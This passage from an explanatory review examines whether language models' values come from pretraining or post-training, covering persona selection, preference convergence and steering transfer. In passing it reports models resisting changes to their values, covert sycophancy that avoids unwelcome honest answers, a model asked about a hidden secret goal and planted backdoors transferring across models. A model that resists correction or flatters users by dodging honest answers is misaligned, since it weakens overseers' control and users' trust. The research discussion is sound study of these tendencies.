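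Armstrong and colleagues' experiment includes a real case of this. Mistral 7B seldom refused harmful requests, but its refusal direction, like those from the other source models, made other models refuse.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed the persona selection model in February 2026. According to this model, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting what people write requires some model of their beliefs, goals and temperament. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. On this view, the axes would come from language modeling and the default position on them from post-training.

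The evidence for the first half includes the Assistant Axis, which Lu and colleagues also found in a base model, and the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from pretraining checkpoints. The most direct evidence for the second half is a test with an imaginary coin. A user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it will get an easy probability question if the coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it lands tails, and the message stops just before the result. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it generally favored whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while the base model it came from typically stayed near 50 percent.

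The model therefore showed a preference after post-training but not before it. But the base model's even odds are weak evidence of indifference, because any good predictor of text should give each side of a fair coin about 50 percent. The test also does not show which task the base model would choose while playing an assistant.

The division is also not clear-cut. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, though these made up under 1 percent of the total in one study. Such features often concern refusal and responses to false information, which are close to the traits that transfer studies use most. Marks and colleagues also note that researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret, which would bias the evidence toward their view.

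Pretraining can also change the default. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) added descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text, the assistant behaved worse after post-training, while descriptions of well-behaved systems had the opposite effect. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that if post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, the assistant may inherit values that nobody intended. In both cases the values come from the pretraining text, so a model trained to predict different text could end up with different values.

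*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post, grants that the persona account is roughly true of current systems but calls it incomplete. A reasoning model drafts several answers, compares them and picks one. The post argues that little of this process involves personas, which can affect only which answers the model drafts and which it picks. Large-scale reinforcement learning strengthens whatever solves the task and so adds its own biases. A system far more capable than any character in its training text would also have to extrapolate, and the author sees no reason to expect its values to develop as human values would. A commenter replies that the motives strengthened throughout post-training would mostly persist as the model improved.

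Marks and colleagues partly agree with the critic. They expect larger post-training runs to make goals that belong to no persona more likely, though they did not find their model less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. If the critic is right, language modeling explains less of the default position in newer systems, and experiments on ordinary chat models will not show how much less.

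### Whether models' preferences converge

Since steering cannot show where models sit by default, the direct evidence has to come from their unsteered choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had them say which they would prefer. They then gave each outcome $x$ a utility with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, chosen to fit the probability $p$ that the model prefers $x$ to another outcome $y$:

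$$p = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns $z$ into a number between 0 and 1. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 percent of the time.

More capable models fitted this formula better and had fewer circular preferences. The largest had cycles in under 1 percent of sampled triples. Utilities also grew more alike across developers as models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues call utility convergence. Developers would not set out to teach some of these common tendencies. For example, larger models were more opposed to having their values changed.

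Part of the convergence may come from measurement noise. If half of the variation in each of two models' measured utilities is noise, the utilities will correlate at only 0.5 even when the underlying preferences are identical. With 5 percent noise they will correlate at 0.95. Smaller models gave less coherent answers, so measured similarity would rise with capability even if the underlying similarity stayed the same. The list also includes both pet parrots and falls in global poverty, and models need only ordinary knowledge of what people value to agree that the second matters more.

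Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made the choices more consequential by having the models carry out the task they picked. They tested 20 models from ten developers. The models' rankings of ten types of question had a median rank correlation of about 0.79. Nearly every model ranked first the questions that Wang and colleagues had built from what models write when free to choose. If all the models shared a first choice but ranked the other nine types at random, the correlation would be about 0.27 on average, so most of the agreement needs another explanation.

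For professional tasks from nine industries, correlations between models were typically 0.5 to 0.6, though a few pairs showed no correlation. With only nine industries, two models with unrelated preferences would reach 0.5 nearly one time in ten. The correlation for any single pair is therefore weak evidence, but the general tendency is unlikely to be chance.

By default, all 20 models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, even with other features of the question held constant. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy and suspect that training on human approval turned open flattery into this less visible form. But people also avoid giving bad news, so the models could have learned the habit from human writing. The origin of the models' dislike of tedious work is also unclear. Wang and colleagues consider it hard to explain by post-training, since developers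 train assistants to be helpful. They had no base models to compare and say that they cannot tell which preferences come from pretraining.

A model may not have one fixed set of preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated such measurements with five models, placing each choice within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a video script. The broad ordering of outcomes held, but the exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A ratio like this may hold when the model is asked directly but not when it faces the same choice while writing an article.

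In a test on 15 countries, Trhlik and colleagues had the models choose which of two countries had, for example, better "vibes" or a more interesting culture. All five shifted toward poorer countries when writing a video script and toward richer ones when they were asked the question on its own. Good predictors of text would share these shifts. But the models' overall leanings differed, and their developers' home countries did not predict those leanings.

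A model's measured preferences may also have little effect on its other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. Wang and colleagues report that the same study then offered models preferred outcomes as a reward for better work and found no reliable effect.

### What else the models share

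Preferences partly converge across models, and trait steering directions partly transfer between them. Whether either result is evidence that values come from language modeling depends on what else the models have in common.

Transfer could also come from post-training, since assistants share its methods and aims. Developers reward helpful, harmless answers, and Wang and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues (2025), who blame such training for rewarding consensus and making different models sound alike. The planted backdoors showed that shared fine-tuning can be enough for transfer. The counterargument is that post-training cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues found that it strengthened some of a model's reactions to personas and weakened others but mostly kept their direction. This fits the view that models inherit the axes and post-training adjusts their strengths.

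Models also learn from overlapping web text. This is compatible with the view that values come from language modeling, since learning from web text is language modeling. But it narrows the conclusion: the dispositions come from a particular body of writing that several developers used, and might not appear in a model that learned from something else. Tice and colleagues' result supports this narrower conclusion.

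Text by and about earlier assistants is the hardest case for the argument, because it carries the effects of one developer's post-training into another's pretraining data. Marks and colleagues believe that such text already influences current assistants' behavior and may gradually build up a concept of an AI assistant for later models to reuse. In one example, they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model said the goal was making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this.

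A base model trained on many AI assistants' answers is therefore a contaminated control. Its sycophancy direction might come from flattery written by people, by chatbots, or by both, and the same caveat applies to the results from pretraining checkpoints.

How serious this problem is depends on the size of the overlap. Mazeika and colleagues propose overlapping pretraining data as the cause of utility convergence but don't measure the overlap, and Marks and colleagues don't estimate how much pretraining text comes from or describes assistants. Researchers could avoid the question by training two base models on separate collections of text written before chat assistants existed, then fitting a map between the models on neutral passages. If a sycophancy direction from one model made the other flatter its readers, and random directions put through the same map did not, neither post-training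 nor other assistants' text could be the cause. This result would show that the models share a sycophancy axis, but researchers would still have to measure how often each model flatters without steering to learn where language modeling alone puts it on that axis.
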